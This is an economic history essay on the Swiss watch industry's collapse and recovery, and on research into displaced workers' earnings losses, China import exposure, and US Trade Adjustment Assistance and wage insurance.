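In 1978 parliament passed a programme, intended mainly for the watch districts, to help regions that depended on a single threatened industry. Swiss newspapers called it the Bonny decree after the official behind it. The federal government could guarantee up to a third of the cost of an investment, subsidise the interest and waive federal taxes if the canton also helped. This place-based policy paid employers to bring new activities and gave nothing directly to displaced workers. Neuchâtel combined it with its own tax breaks to recruit foreign companies.

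The aid did not close the gap within ten years. In the 1980s manufacturing employment still fell much faster in watch cantons than elsewhere, and Twinam found no statistically significant evidence that other employment grew faster there. The outcome might have been worse without the aid, but the region did not quickly replace the jobs it had lost.

The largest rescue came from the banks. Two groups dominated the industry by the late 1970s. ASUAG, which the banks and the government had helped to create in 1931, made most of the country's movements, the working parts inside a watch, and employed about a quarter of all watch workers in 1978. SSIH owned Omega and Tissot. Its sales fell from 12.4 million watches in 1974 to 1.9 million in 1982, and its workforce from 7,300 to 3,400. *The Comeback of the Swiss Watch Industry on the World Market* (Donzé, 2011) reports that the banks put more than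 900 million francs into the two groups between 1981 and 1983. On the advice of the consultant Nicolas Hayek, the banks then merged the groups into the company now called Swatch Group. The banks were protecting their loans and wanted to leave as soon as they could, but without them the country might have lost its main supplier of movements and several of its best-known brands.

### From the Swatch to the luxury watch

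The merged company's most famous product was the Swatch, a plastic quartz watch that went on sale in 1983. The company's engineers cut the number of parts to 51 and designed the watch for automatic assembly, so it could be made in Switzerland despite high wages. Buyers treated it as a fashion item, and many owned several.

Most of the Swatch's parent group's sales came from other products, although popular accounts say that the Swatch saved the industry. Donzé estimates its share from export figures for non-metal watches, most of which were Swatches. These exports were worth 16% of the group's sales in 1985–90, 23% in the early 1990s and less than 10% after 1999. The Swatch's true share was somewhat higher, because the figures leave out metal Swatches and sales within Switzerland.

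Reorganising production mattered more in the 1980s. The group concentrated movement production in one subsidiary, ETA, and Omega, Longines and Rado stopped making their own movements between 1984 and 1987. Omega cut its range from about 1,600 models to 284 by 1986. The group's annual output per employee rose from 3,329 watches and movements in 1984 to 6,075 in 1992. The group also opened factories in Thailand, Malaysia and China, and the share of its workforce in Switzerland fell from 80% in the mid-1980s to 54% in 1998. These changes made the group profitable again but did not bring many jobs back to the Jura.

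The move into luxury began in 1983, when the watch manager Jean-Claude Biver and a partner bought the dormant Blancpain brand for 18,000 francs. They refused to make quartz watches and sold mechanical ones as works of traditional craft. Sales grew from 8.9 million francs in 1985 to 56 million in 1991. Hayek bought the company in 1992, largely for Biver's marketing skill, and had him apply the same approach to Omega.

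Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, traces how people went from buying Swiss watches as precision instruments to buying them as fashion accessories and finally as luxury goods. A cheap quartz watch kept better time than any mechanical one, but buyers no longer cared much about accuracy. Switzerland's share of world watch exports by value fell from 55% to about 30% in the crisis and was back at 55% by 2008.

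Export figures collected by Donzé, which include movements sold separately, show how much the business changed:

| Swiss exports | 1980 | 1990 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical (millions) | 37 | 4 | 6 |
| Average value, mechanical (francs) | 51 | 624 | 1,806 |
| Quartz (millions) | 10 | 38 | 26 |
| Average value, quartz (francs) | 90 | 92 | 167 |
| Mechanical share of total value | 68% | 42% | 72% |

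Raffaelli puts more weight on what watches mean to buyers, and Donzé on factories, distribution and brand management. Each seems right for a different period. Cheaper production explains most of the recovery before 1990, but it does not explain why people paid thirty-five times as much for a mechanical watch in 2010 as in 1980, although consumer prices less than doubled over that period.

Government policy helped keep the work in Switzerland. From 1971, a company could label a watch "Swiss Made" only if it was assembled and inspected in Switzerland and at least half of the movement's parts, by value, were Swiss. The rule allowed firms to keep costs down by buying simple parts in Asia. The rule became much more valuable once customers were paying for tradition.

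### Who got the new jobs

Repositioning eventually created jobs, because an expensive watch takes more work to make. The industry exported roughly 800 watches and movements per worker in 1970, and about 225 watches per worker in 2025. *Boom in watchmaking industry employment* (2023), on the Swiss government's small-business website kmu.admin.ch, reports 60,823 employees in September 2022, more than 70% of them with qualifications. By September 2025 the industry had 64,807 employees.

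Few of the people who lost their jobs in the 1970s can have benefited from the industry's recovery. A woman who lost her job at 30 in 1975 reached pension age in 2009, when the industry employed only about 50,000 people. Some workers surely went back in the 1990s. But no study has tracked the displaced workers individually, as researchers did with British miners, so their losses are largely unknown.

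The watch towns did not regain their lost population when the industry recovered. Switzerland's population grew by more than 38% between 1970 and 2018, but Biel, Grenchen, La Chaux-de-Fonds, Le Locle, Neuchâtel and St. Imier all shrank. Many of the people who now work in their factories commute from France.

### Short-time work in the 2024–26 downturn

The industry began to shrink again in 2024. kmu.admin.ch's *Watchmaking industry remains under pressure* (2026) reports that exports fell for a second year in 2025, by 1.7% to 25.6 billion francs. Sales in China had dropped by more than a third in two years, the United States had imposed tariffs, and record highs in gold and the franc made Swiss watches more expensive abroad.

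This time employers could use short-time work. The Swiss scheme replaces 80% of lost pay, so firms can cut output without losing workers who took years to train. Support normally lasts up to twelve months, but the government extended the limit to eighteen in 2024 and to twenty-four in late 2025. In the canton of Jura, firms employing about 4,000 people, around a tenth of the workforce, applied for it in the autumn of 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Jura region hit hard by US tariffs*. Not all of those employees went onto reduced hours, but the canton's economics minister warned that the system was close to overload.

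Watch employment fell by only 835 jobs, or 1.3%, in the year to September 2025. Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid* reports that the employers' association credits short-time work with limiting the losses. That is plausible, but the association's members receive the subsidy, and nobody can observe how many jobs they would have cut without it. The decline was again uneven, with Neuchâtel losing 3.5% of its watch jobs and Jura 3.2%, while the Geneva region gained 3%.

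Short-time work is meant for a temporary fall in demand, but some of this fall may be permanent. Exports grew by 2.7% in the first nine months of 2026, but Bilanz's *Uhrenindustrie in der Krise* (2026) attributes the growth to very expensive brands and reports that many others were putting staff on short time or cutting jobs. *High-end boom masks Swiss watch industry polarisation* (Swithinbank, 2026) attributes three-quarters of growth to the most expensive watches. In October 2026, Montblanc announced job cuts at its watch business in Le Locle, and Zenith, in the same town, began consulting its staff about a mass layoff. According to *Schock für Uhrenindustrie im Jurabogen* (Grosjean, 2026), Zenith plans to cut about half of its 200 jobs there and make only luxury watches. Its workers are resisting with their union's help.

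If demand for mid-priced watches does not return, two years of short-time work will have delayed some layoffs without preventing them. The delay still helps workers who use it to look for another job or who reach retirement in the meantime. But it can also keep people with an employer that has no long-term work for them, as short time did in Lancashire's cotton mills. Moving further upmarket can also eliminate jobs, as Zenith's plan shows, even though the same strategy created them for twenty years.

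### Besançon, where the industry did not recover

Comparing Switzerland with Besançon, the centre of French watchmaking, can help show which Swiss actions contributed to the industry's recovery. Besançon is about forty miles from La Chaux-de-Fonds, and its watchmakers had similar skills and faced the same competitors.

Lip, the best-known watch company in Besançon, France, collapsed in 1973 with about 1,300 employees. The workers occupied the factory, made and sold watches, and paid their own wages. About 100,000 people marched through the city to support them. New owners restarted the company in 1974, but it failed again in 1976. The cooperatives that followed employed only a small part of the old workforce. Employment in the French watch industry, most of it in and around Besançon, fell by roughly four-fifths over the following decades.

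French companies tried some of the same remedies as the Swiss. France Ébauches centralised the production of movements and made them in very large numbers, but went bankrupt in the mid-1990s. In the early 1980s the government encouraged Matra, an arms and electronics group, to combine several watch brands, but Matra gave up within a few years. Mergers and centralised production were evidently not enough. Switzerland also had the "Swiss Made" label, more luxury brands and banks willing to absorb heavy losses, though two cases are too few to tell which of these was decisive. French luxury groups later invested in Swiss watchmaking, and one of them, LVMH, now owns Zenith.

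Yet Besançon itself fared about as well as the Swiss watch towns, or better. Its population fell from about 120,000 in 1975 to 113,000 in 1982, when a large synthetic-fibre factory also closed, and had recovered to almost 118,000 by 1999. La Chaux-de-Fonds lost twice the share of its residents in the 1970s and had regained almost none of them by 2000. Besançon had a university, a large hospital and the offices of a regional capital, and some of its precision engineers moved into medical devices and aircraft parts. Having other employers seems to have mattered more to the city than saving the watch industry.

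The Swiss recovery also benefited the French side of the border, from which thousands of people commute to watchmaking factories in the Swiss Jura. They earn Swiss wages, but if they are laid off they claim unemployment benefit in France.

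## What displaced workers and their towns lost: evidence from 1993 to 2026

No one measured the Swiss watchmakers' losses, but economists have since measured those of many other displaced workers, using payroll records that governments collect for taxes and unemployment insurance. These records show what each person earned from each employer over many years. The losses were much larger than most economists had expected. Around 2000, according to *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), most economists thought that people who lost their jobs to imports could readily move to other industries. They also expected any damage to spread thinly across low-skilled workers nationwide rather than fall much harder on particular towns.

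### Pennsylvania, 1974–86

By 1993 there was good evidence that displaced workers did not recover easily. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used the quarterly earnings of 5% of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. These data are more reliable than surveys that ask people about past job losses, because people report fewer losses as time passes.

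The study followed 6,435 people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986. The employers had cut at least 30% of their jobs since the late 1970s, so most of the people who left had probably been laid off. Jacobson and his co-authors compared them with people who stayed with the same employer throughout.

Workers who left their jobs in the last three months of 1981 illustrate the method. They earned $2,804 a year less than the comparison group in 1974–79 and $8,008 less by 1986, in 1987 prices. The gap had grown by about $5,200, or 24% of their former pay. Their own pay had fallen by only $2,100, and the rest of the loss was pay growth they missed, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have left out more than half of the loss.

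Five years after leaving, workers across the whole sample still earned about 25% less than expected, and the gap barely narrowed after the third year. Their pay had begun to fall behind about three years before they left, partly because of temporary layoffs. If the losses lasted until age 65, they would total about $80,000 per worker in present value, or more than three years' pay. Unemployment could explain at most a quarter of that total, and lower earnings in later jobs accounted for the rest.

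| Displaced workers | Loss in first year (% of 1979 pay) | Loss in fifth year (% of 1979 pay) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 27 |
| Steel and other primary metals | 58 | 40 |
| Finance, insurance and property | 18 | 3.5 |
| Pittsburgh, displaced in 1982 | 50 | 34 |
| Philadelphia, displaced in 1985 | 28 | 19 |
| Factory workers rehired in the same narrow industry | 28 | 17 |
| Factory workers who left manufacturing | 52 | 38 |

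Factory workers who left manufacturing lost about twice as much as those who stayed in the same narrow industry, which would fit with their skills being specific to that industry. But even the workers who stayed lost 17%, so part of their old wage must have depended on the particular employer, perhaps because of seniority, a strong union or knowledge of how that firm worked. Finance workers may have done better because their skills were easier to transfer or because their industry was still hiring. Losses differed surprisingly little by age.

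These estimates leave out about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left their jobs, because they never appeared in Pennsylvania's payroll records again. Some had moved away or become self-employed, and others never worked again. Counting them all as earning nothing would raise the average loss by about 15 percentage points. But such long-serving workers made up only about 18% of displaced Americans in those years, and people with less seniority usually had less to lose.

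### Recessions and outdated skills

National records later showed how much the timing of a layoff matters. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or under with at least three years in their jobs. They counted a man as displaced if he left an employer of 50 or more people that was permanently cutting at least 30% of its workforce.

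Men displaced when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the next twenty years, while those displaced when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. British coal miners, who also lost their jobs in a period of high unemployment, lost between 3.9 and 6 years' pay. All these figures discount later losses by 5% a year.

Recessions also displace more people. The share of these men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs rose from 1.9% in 1980 to 5% in 1983, and the yearly rates for 1980–85 add up to more than 20%. Unemployment rates can understate the harm a recession does, because a man who has taken a worse job no longer counts as unemployed.

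Davis and von Wachter also checked whether standard models of unemployment could produce such losses. The basic models, in which a worker who finds another job has nearly recovered, predicted only about a tenth of them. A richer model, in which workers work their way back up from worse jobs, predicted less than a quarter. But they also point out that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little hardship. American employers laid off about 7% of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011, and only a small part of those layoffs fits the study's definition of displacement.

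New technology can make the losses worse by changing the job a displaced worker hopes to return to. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska used online job ads to measure how quickly employers in each occupation were adding requirements for computer and software skills. They combined this with a national survey of displaced Americans and estimated that technological change explained 45% of the average fall in earnings after job loss.

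A bookkeeper who has used the same system for fifteen years may keep her pay as long as her employer survives. If it closes, other employers may want software she has never learned, and she may take a lower-paid job that needs only her old skills. The estimate assumes that occupations with fast and slow technological change would otherwise have had similar losses, which is hard to verify. Still, it suggests why training before a layoff could be worth more than the same training afterwards, when the worker is already short of money.

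### Why slow decline cost less in Sweden

Losses are much smaller on average when an occupation shrinks gradually. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), Per-Anders Edin and colleagues followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. They used American employment records to identify occupations that had shrunk by more than a quarter over about three decades, mostly because of technology. They compared Swedes who had worked in those occupations in the mid-1980s with similar Swedes in other occupations, taking account of education, earlier pay and, where available, test scores from military service.

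Swedish workers who started in a declining occupation earned only 2% to 5% less in total over 28 years. Sudden closures reduced earnings more. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) compares displaced Swedish workers with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers earned 24% less after one year and still earned 8% less after ten.

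Attrition explains much of the difference. An occupation that loses a quarter of its jobs over thirty years shrinks by about 1% a year, so most workers can stay until they choose to leave, and those who change occupation can keep earning a wage while they wait for a good offer. The study does not count losses among young people who would otherwise have entered the occupation.

The average for closures also includes only workers who lost their jobs, while the average for declining occupations includes everyone who started in them, displaced or not. If a fifth of the workers in a declining occupation were displaced and each lost 16% of lifetime pay, while the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be about 3%. Slow decline may therefore protect workers mainly by displacing fewer of them, and do little for those it does displace. The lowest-paid workers within each declining occupation lost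 8% to 11%, more than twice the average.

### What a mass layoff does to the neighbours

Layoffs can also cause job losses at other firms, as happened around the Ruhr's coal mines. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2020), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, compared employment over time in German regions that had a mass layoff and similar regions that did not. The affected regions lost many more jobs than the original employer had cut, especially in that employer's broad industry.

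People who had been working in those regions did better than the regions did. Workers under 50 lost no employment on average, even as the regions declined, because enough of them found jobs elsewhere. Workers over 50 were less likely to move and did lose work.

Other studies disagree about how far the damage spreads. Across seven European countries in 2010–18, Braakmann and Vermeulen estimate that a mass layoff reduced regional employment by 2% to 6%, with the largest effects when manufacturers moved production elsewhere. But *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment* (vom Berge and Schmillen, 2023) used the exact addresses of German workplaces and found that changes at nearby employers offset some of the loss. The difference may again depend on whether neighbouring employers are doing well enough to hire.

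### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

China's rise as a manufacturer hurt whole industries at once. Its share of world manufacturing exports grew from 2.3% in 1991 to 18.8% in 2013. Because few people had expected this growth and China's own reforms caused most of it, the episode is unusually useful for studying how imports affect jobs.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 American commuting zones in *The China Syndrome* (2013). A zone's exposure depended on which goods it made. The version of the measure in Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, is

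$$\Delta IP_i = \sum_j s_{ij}\,\frac{\Delta M_j}{Y_j + M_j - X_j}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the share of zone *i*'s workers employed in industry *j* in 2000, and $\Delta M_j$ is the growth in American imports of that industry's goods from China between 2000 and 2007. The denominator is the size of the American market for those goods in 1991, which equals domestic production plus imports minus exports. If the growth in Chinese furniture imports equals 15% of the 1991 American furniture market, furniture adds 3 percentage points to the exposure of a zone with 20% of its workers in furniture, and 0.3 points to that of a zone with 2%.

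Imports may also rise because Americans are buying more furniture, or because American factories are failing for some other reason. To remove these influences, the researchers predicted each zone's exposure from the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If sales of Chinese furniture were growing in all of them, the cause was probably in China. The method could still give wrong results if the same industries were declining across the rich world for reasons unrelated to China.

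The 2013 study found that exposed zones lost manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, and that more people there left the labour force. Payments for unemployment, disability and early retirement also rose there. The study attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. The 2016 review concluded that wages and labour-force participation stayed low for at least ten years, and that other industries had not yet made up for the lost jobs.

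### The jobs came back, mostly for other people

*Places versus people* extends the evidence to 2019 and adds records that track individual workers in 43 states. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which is roughly the difference between an average zone and one more exposed than about five-sixths of zones.

| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
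|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs (% of working-age population in 2000) | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs (same measure) | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs (same measure) | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Relative to other zones, the more exposed zones had lost about one in seven of their manufacturing jobs by 2019 but had gained jobs overall. Their population had grown faster than employment, so their employment rate was still lower, though the difference was no longer statistically significant. For example, if a town with 10,000 working-age residents and 7,000 jobs gained 500 working-age residents and 200 jobs, its employment rate would fall from 70% to about 69%.

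Most of the new jobs went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 or to immigrants taking their first recorded American job. Women, college graduates and American-born Hispanics gained the most. The jobs were largely in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. About 62% of the net gain was in jobs that would have been in the lowest-paid third in 2000, and only 6% was in the best-paid third. Employment fell among American-born white and Black workers without college degrees. Black workers held only 9% of manufacturing jobs in 2000, but their share of the net losses was almost as large as white workers' share.

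It is less certain that import competition caused the new jobs. Gains of 3.5 points are far larger than the losses they supposedly followed, and exposed zones may have been attracting people for other reasons, such as cheap housing. When Autor and colleagues controlled for earlier population trends, their estimate of growth in the working-age population fell from 5% to 3%. They suggest former factory workers retired locally, bringing in federal pension and health-care money that paid for new service jobs. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it.

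Among people who had manufacturing jobs in 2000, the employment rate in 2010 was about 1 percentage point lower for each standard deviation of exposure. By 2019 that gap had narrowed to about 0.3 points. These workers were 1.2 points less likely to hold a manufacturing job in the same zone and 1.6 points less likely to work in another zone, but 2.5 points more likely to have a local job outside manufacturing.

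Most of these workers were employed again, but often in worse jobs. Those from the lowest- and middle-paid thirds became less likely to reach the top third. Employment recovered among people from well-paying manufacturing industries, but they moved towards industries that pay similar workers less. Only the best-paid third came close to a full recovery. These averages cover everyone who worked in manufacturing in an exposed zone, including people who kept their jobs, so they probably understate the losses of displaced workers.

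The most surprising finding was that few people moved away, whereas young people had left the Swiss watch towns. Workers in exposed zones were less likely than others to take jobs elsewhere, and fewer outsiders came to replace those who did leave. Moving costs money, many people depend on relatives nearby, and cheaper housing is another reason to stay. Other towns that needed factory workers may also have been losing jobs to the same imports. It is not clear from the study which of these reasons mattered most.

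### Europe and Canada

Barreto and colleagues applied the same method to the OECD's payroll data, which cover 14 countries, and took the American estimates from *Places versus people*. For Europe they counted imports from Central and Eastern Europe as well as China. The table again shows the effect by 2018 of one standard deviation of exposure, as a percentage of the initial working-age population.

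| | Manufacturing jobs | Other jobs | All jobs | When gains began to exceed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.25 to −1.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 | 2013 |
| Germany | −1.0 | +2.1 | +1.1 | From the start |
| Nine Western European countries, including Germany | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.2 | 2015 |
| Canada | −0.4 | No offsetting gain | Still lower | Not by 2018 |

The chapter gives both American figures for manufacturing, and the smaller one is more consistent with its total. The size of a one-standard-deviation rise in imports also differs by country, so part of the gap between the United States and Europe may reflect a larger rise in American imports. As a share of manufacturing jobs, the losses were closer, at about one in seven in the United States and one in ten in Western Europe.

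Germany's advantage was probably its exports. Its factories sold machinery to the countries whose goods were replacing some German products, and earlier research found that this trade created more German manufacturing jobs than it destroyed. American furniture towns had few comparable customers in China. Years of restrained wage growth may also have helped Germany.

Workers moving into other industries accounted for only 12% of the decline in manufacturing employment in Western Europe and 14% in the United States. Moves between regions accounted for similarly small shares. Most of the American decline came from younger generations replacing older ones. In Western Europe, working-age people leaving employment also contributed to the decline, and migrants from Central and Eastern Europe filled many of the new jobs in other industries.

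Barreto and colleagues also studied exposure to digital technology, measured from patents linked to each region's industries. Between 2012 and 2017, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with employment gains of 0.4 points in Europe and the United States and 2 points in Canada. But routine manual jobs declined in regions where the new technology suited those tasks, except in Germany, and most people who lost these jobs left employment. The estimates cover a period before generative AI, so they provide little evidence about office workers who face it now.

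In the OECD's long-run study, places under industrial pressure that coped or recovered within a decade tended to have more colleges and universities, a broader range of services and younger populations. Besançon had at least the first two. It is hard to know how much a new university would help elsewhere, because students and employers also prefer towns that already have good prospects. The Ruhr gained several universities and still had high unemployment fifty years later.

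### When a place recovers without its workers

Only records that follow laid-off workers over time can show whether they regained their earnings. Their town's employment rate is a better guide than its number of jobs, but the rate can improve simply because older workers retire and drop out of the calculation.

A region's job losses do not prove that everyone who once worked there is worse off. The younger Germans in Gathmann and colleagues' study kept working while their regions lost jobs.

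Aid to a town and aid to its displaced workers can benefit different people. A subsidy that brings an employer to a former factory town may help the next generation and attract newcomers but do little for a displaced machinist of 55. Aid to individual workers, as Trade Adjustment Assistance provided to Americans displaced by imports, can reach him but will not replace the town's lost customers or tax revenue. However, former factory workers in the American areas exposed to import competition seldom moved, so some of them could also benefit from new local jobs if employers would hire them.

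### Did trade reduce jobs overall?

Some economists argue that studies of Chinese imports leave out the jobs created by trade. Robert Feenstra and Akira Sasahara estimated in 2018 that American imports of goods from China eliminated demand for about 2 million jobs between 1995 and 2011, while growth in goods exports to all countries created demand for 3.7 million. Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found in *US Exports and Employment* (2019) that jobs created by export growth largely offset those lost to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007.

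The two sides largely agree about the effect of imports. Daron Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The two sides disagree about what gains to weigh against that loss. Autor and colleagues reply in *Places versus people* that a net gain in manufacturing jobs from trade is hard to reconcile with how steeply American manufacturing employment fell in the 2000s. But that fall doesn't rule out a net gain from trade, because rising productivity could have eliminated factory jobs even while trade was adding some.

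A stronger objection is that Feenstra and Sasahara compare imports from China with exports to every country. Many of those exports would have grown even if China had stayed poor, so the jobs they created do not offset the effect of Chinese imports. The comparison is more useful for judging trade as a whole.

Regional studies cannot establish the national total either. They compare more exposed zones with less exposed ones, so they miss anything that affected all zones equally, such as lower prices that left households with more to spend. If trade added jobs in the less exposed zones, part of the measured gap would reflect those gains rather than job losses in the more exposed zones.

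Even a favourable national total would have helped few of the workers who lost their jobs. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2024 that about 40% of the shift from factory to service jobs caused by Chinese imports between 1997 and 2007 occurred within companies that cut factory jobs while expanding their service operations, often in other regions. The payroll records in *Places versus people* suggest few of the factory workers moved into those service jobs.

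## Adjustment assistance, wage insurance and aid to places, 1962–2022

American politicians knew decades before the surge in Chinese imports that freer trade would put some people out of work, and in 1962 they created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to help them. The programme offered income support, retraining and relocation money to workers displaced by imports. It lasted sixty years but missed many of the people who needed it, and economists still disagree about how much it helped those it reached.

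### The bargain of 1962 and the first 26 petitions

The idea of adjustment assistance came from David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, who proposed it in 1954 to a presidential commission on foreign economic policy. The commission voted it down by 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator and campaigned on it in 1960, which helped him win union support. As president, he wanted Congress to let him cut tariffs. Leibenluft describes the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 as a bargain in which unions accepted lower tariffs in return for help for displaced workers.

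*Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) identifies three aims of the programme: easing workers' move to new jobs, compensating them for their loss, and relieving political pressure for trade protection. The government had to pay workers to achieve the first two, but it could achieve the third just by promising aid, at least until workers tried to claim it.

The new allowances, together with unemployment insurance, could replace up to 75% of a worker's previous wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks during free training. But workers had to show that trade agreements had caused imports to rise, and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. A shoe worker whose factory closed could fail the first test if a change in fashion explained the rise in imports, or the second if old machinery explained the closure. Congress had tightened the wording during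 negotiations, and the Tariff Commission, which decided the cases, interpreted it even more strictly. Workers filed 26 petitions in roughly the first six years and won none. The first approvals came in November 1969.

### Expansion, cuts and expiry

Unions came to call the programme "burial insurance". Congress tried to make it work by loosening the eligibility test in the Trade Act of 1974. Imports no longer had to result from a trade agreement, and they needed only to be an important cause of the layoffs. Officials also had to decide each case within 60 days. They certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980.

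In 1981 Congress cut the allowances at Ronald Reagan's request. His administration also judged petitions more harshly, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Applications dropped so much that one expert suspected many workers thought the programme had closed.

Congress later rebuilt TAA piece by piece, usually to win votes for a trade bill. In 1993 it extended the program to workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada, and in 2002 it added a tax credit for health insurance. The 2009 stimulus law extended TAA to service workers and let people in training draw income support for up to two and a half years. Officials certified about 280,000 workers in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980. But TAA still depended on the politics of trade, and Congress let it lapse in 2022 when the two parties disagreed over trade agreements. Since then it has served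 only workers whose petitions had already succeeded. In March 2026 Leibenluft reported that the Trump administration was proposing to end aid to those workers too.

### Two evaluations with opposite answers

The Labor Department commissioned the largest evaluation of TAA from the research organisations Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarises the results. The researchers could not assign help at random, because every worker with a certified petition was legally entitled to it. Instead they matched participants with unemployment claimants who were ineligible for TAA but similar in age, education, work history and local area. Most people in both groups had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006.

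Participants spent about eight times as many weeks in education and training as the comparison group, so at first they earned much less. In the fourth year they earned either about the same or $3,300 less, depending on which claimants the researchers compared them with. Only 37% of those who trained for an occupation and had a job in the fourth year were working in that occupation. About half the participants drew income support without taking TAA-funded training, and they did worst.

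A companion report by Dolfin and Schochet (2012), *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, counted public spending as well as lost earnings and put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used the evaluation to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

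Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable result by using the largely arbitrary assignment of petitions to Labor Department investigators. Petitions went largely to whoever had time, and some investigators approved far more than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could have quite different chances of getting help. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of their other cases that they had approved, and followed almost 300,000 workers in payroll records from 1990 to 2011.

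An investigator who was 10 percentage points more lenient raised a worker's chance of approval by about 6 points. If workers assigned to such an investigator earned an average of $3,000 more over ten years (an invented figure), the implied gain from approval would be $3,000 ÷ 0.06, or $50,000, because only 6 in 100 of them owed their approval to the extra leniency.

Hyman found that workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years their total earnings were about $50,000 higher than they would otherwise have been. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work.

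| | Mathematica evaluation | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Similar unemployment claimants | Similar workers with stricter investigators |
| Followed for | Four years | Ten years |
| Effect on earnings | None, or −$3,300, in the fourth year | About +$50,000 in total |
| Result for society, after costs | −$53,802 per participant | Return of 0% to 9.1% a year |

The two headline figures measure different things, since the $50,000 leaves out what the programme cost. A fairer comparison is with Hyman's estimate of the social return, which ranges from breaking even to a good investment. That estimate depends on how much economic damage is assumed to come from the taxes needed to fund the programme, and it is −3% under the most pessimistic assumption Hyman tried.

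Part of the remaining disagreement may come from who signed up. A laid-off worker who expected a new job within weeks had little reason to begin two years of training, so participants may have had worse prospects than claimants who looked the same on paper. Matching cannot correct for that difference. Comparing workers whose cases went to different investigators largely avoids the problem, because workers did not choose their investigator, and Hyman found that their earlier pay and other characteristics hardly predicted which kind they got.

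The recession of 2008–09 probably also affected the results of the Mathematica evaluation. About half of the trainees finished their courses after the recession began, while many people in the comparison group had found work before it.

The evaluators also suggested that four years was too short to see the full benefit of training. Hyman's results give this little support, because yearly gains were large soon after training and had faded to nothing by the tenth year. D'Amico and Schochet calculated that to come out ahead, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement, which Hyman's results suggest is unlikely.

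Hyman's design is the more convincing of the two, but an investigator's leniency affects the outcome only in borderline cases, so the estimate may not apply to workers whose jobs had obviously gone abroad. Hyman also left out people who had earned more than $50,000 a year.

Neither study settles what kind of training works. Hyman found that the gains did not fade in states where courses were longer, and suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that soon became outdated. D'Amico and Schochet found no link between length and results, but found that workers who started training sooner did better. Training under TAA cost $13,623 per participant, according to The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, compared with $2,861 in the general federal programme for displaced workers.

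### How wage insurance works

From 2002, workers aged 50 or over could receive wage insurance under TAA instead of retraining. Few received it until 2009, when Congress relaxed the rules. The programme then paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

A worker who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year, for a total income of $45,000. If the new job paid $30,000, the worker would receive $10,000, for a total of $40,000, but would reach the maximum after a year. The payments halve the $10,000 gap between the two jobs, so the worker gains less by holding out for the better one. Workers who stayed unemployed after their ordinary benefits ran out also lost part of the two years.

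Wage insurance could backfire if people settled for bad jobs and were stuck in them once the payments stopped. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) tested this by comparing workers who lost their jobs just before and just after they turned 50. Apart from their eligibility, the two groups should have been nearly identical.

Turning 50 also makes it easier to qualify for disability benefits, which discourages work. To remove this effect, Hyman and colleagues made the same comparison among workers whose TAA petitions had failed, making them ineligible for wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, employment among workers whose petitions had succeeded was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it. Among those whose petitions had failed, it was 7.7 points lower, so the two estimates differ by 16.5 points.

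Nearly half of that estimate therefore depends on the assumption that the disability rules would have affected both groups equally. A check at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change, supports this assumption. Employment in the successful group fell at that age by about as much as it had in the unsuccessful group at 50.

Over the first two years, eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points. The effect had faded to zero by the end of the fourth year, but by then eligible workers had earned a total of $18,260 more, or about 27% more, than workers just too young to qualify, not counting the payments themselves. Most of the gain came from going back to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that these workers took worse jobs, and eligibility did not make them more likely to change industry or move to another county.

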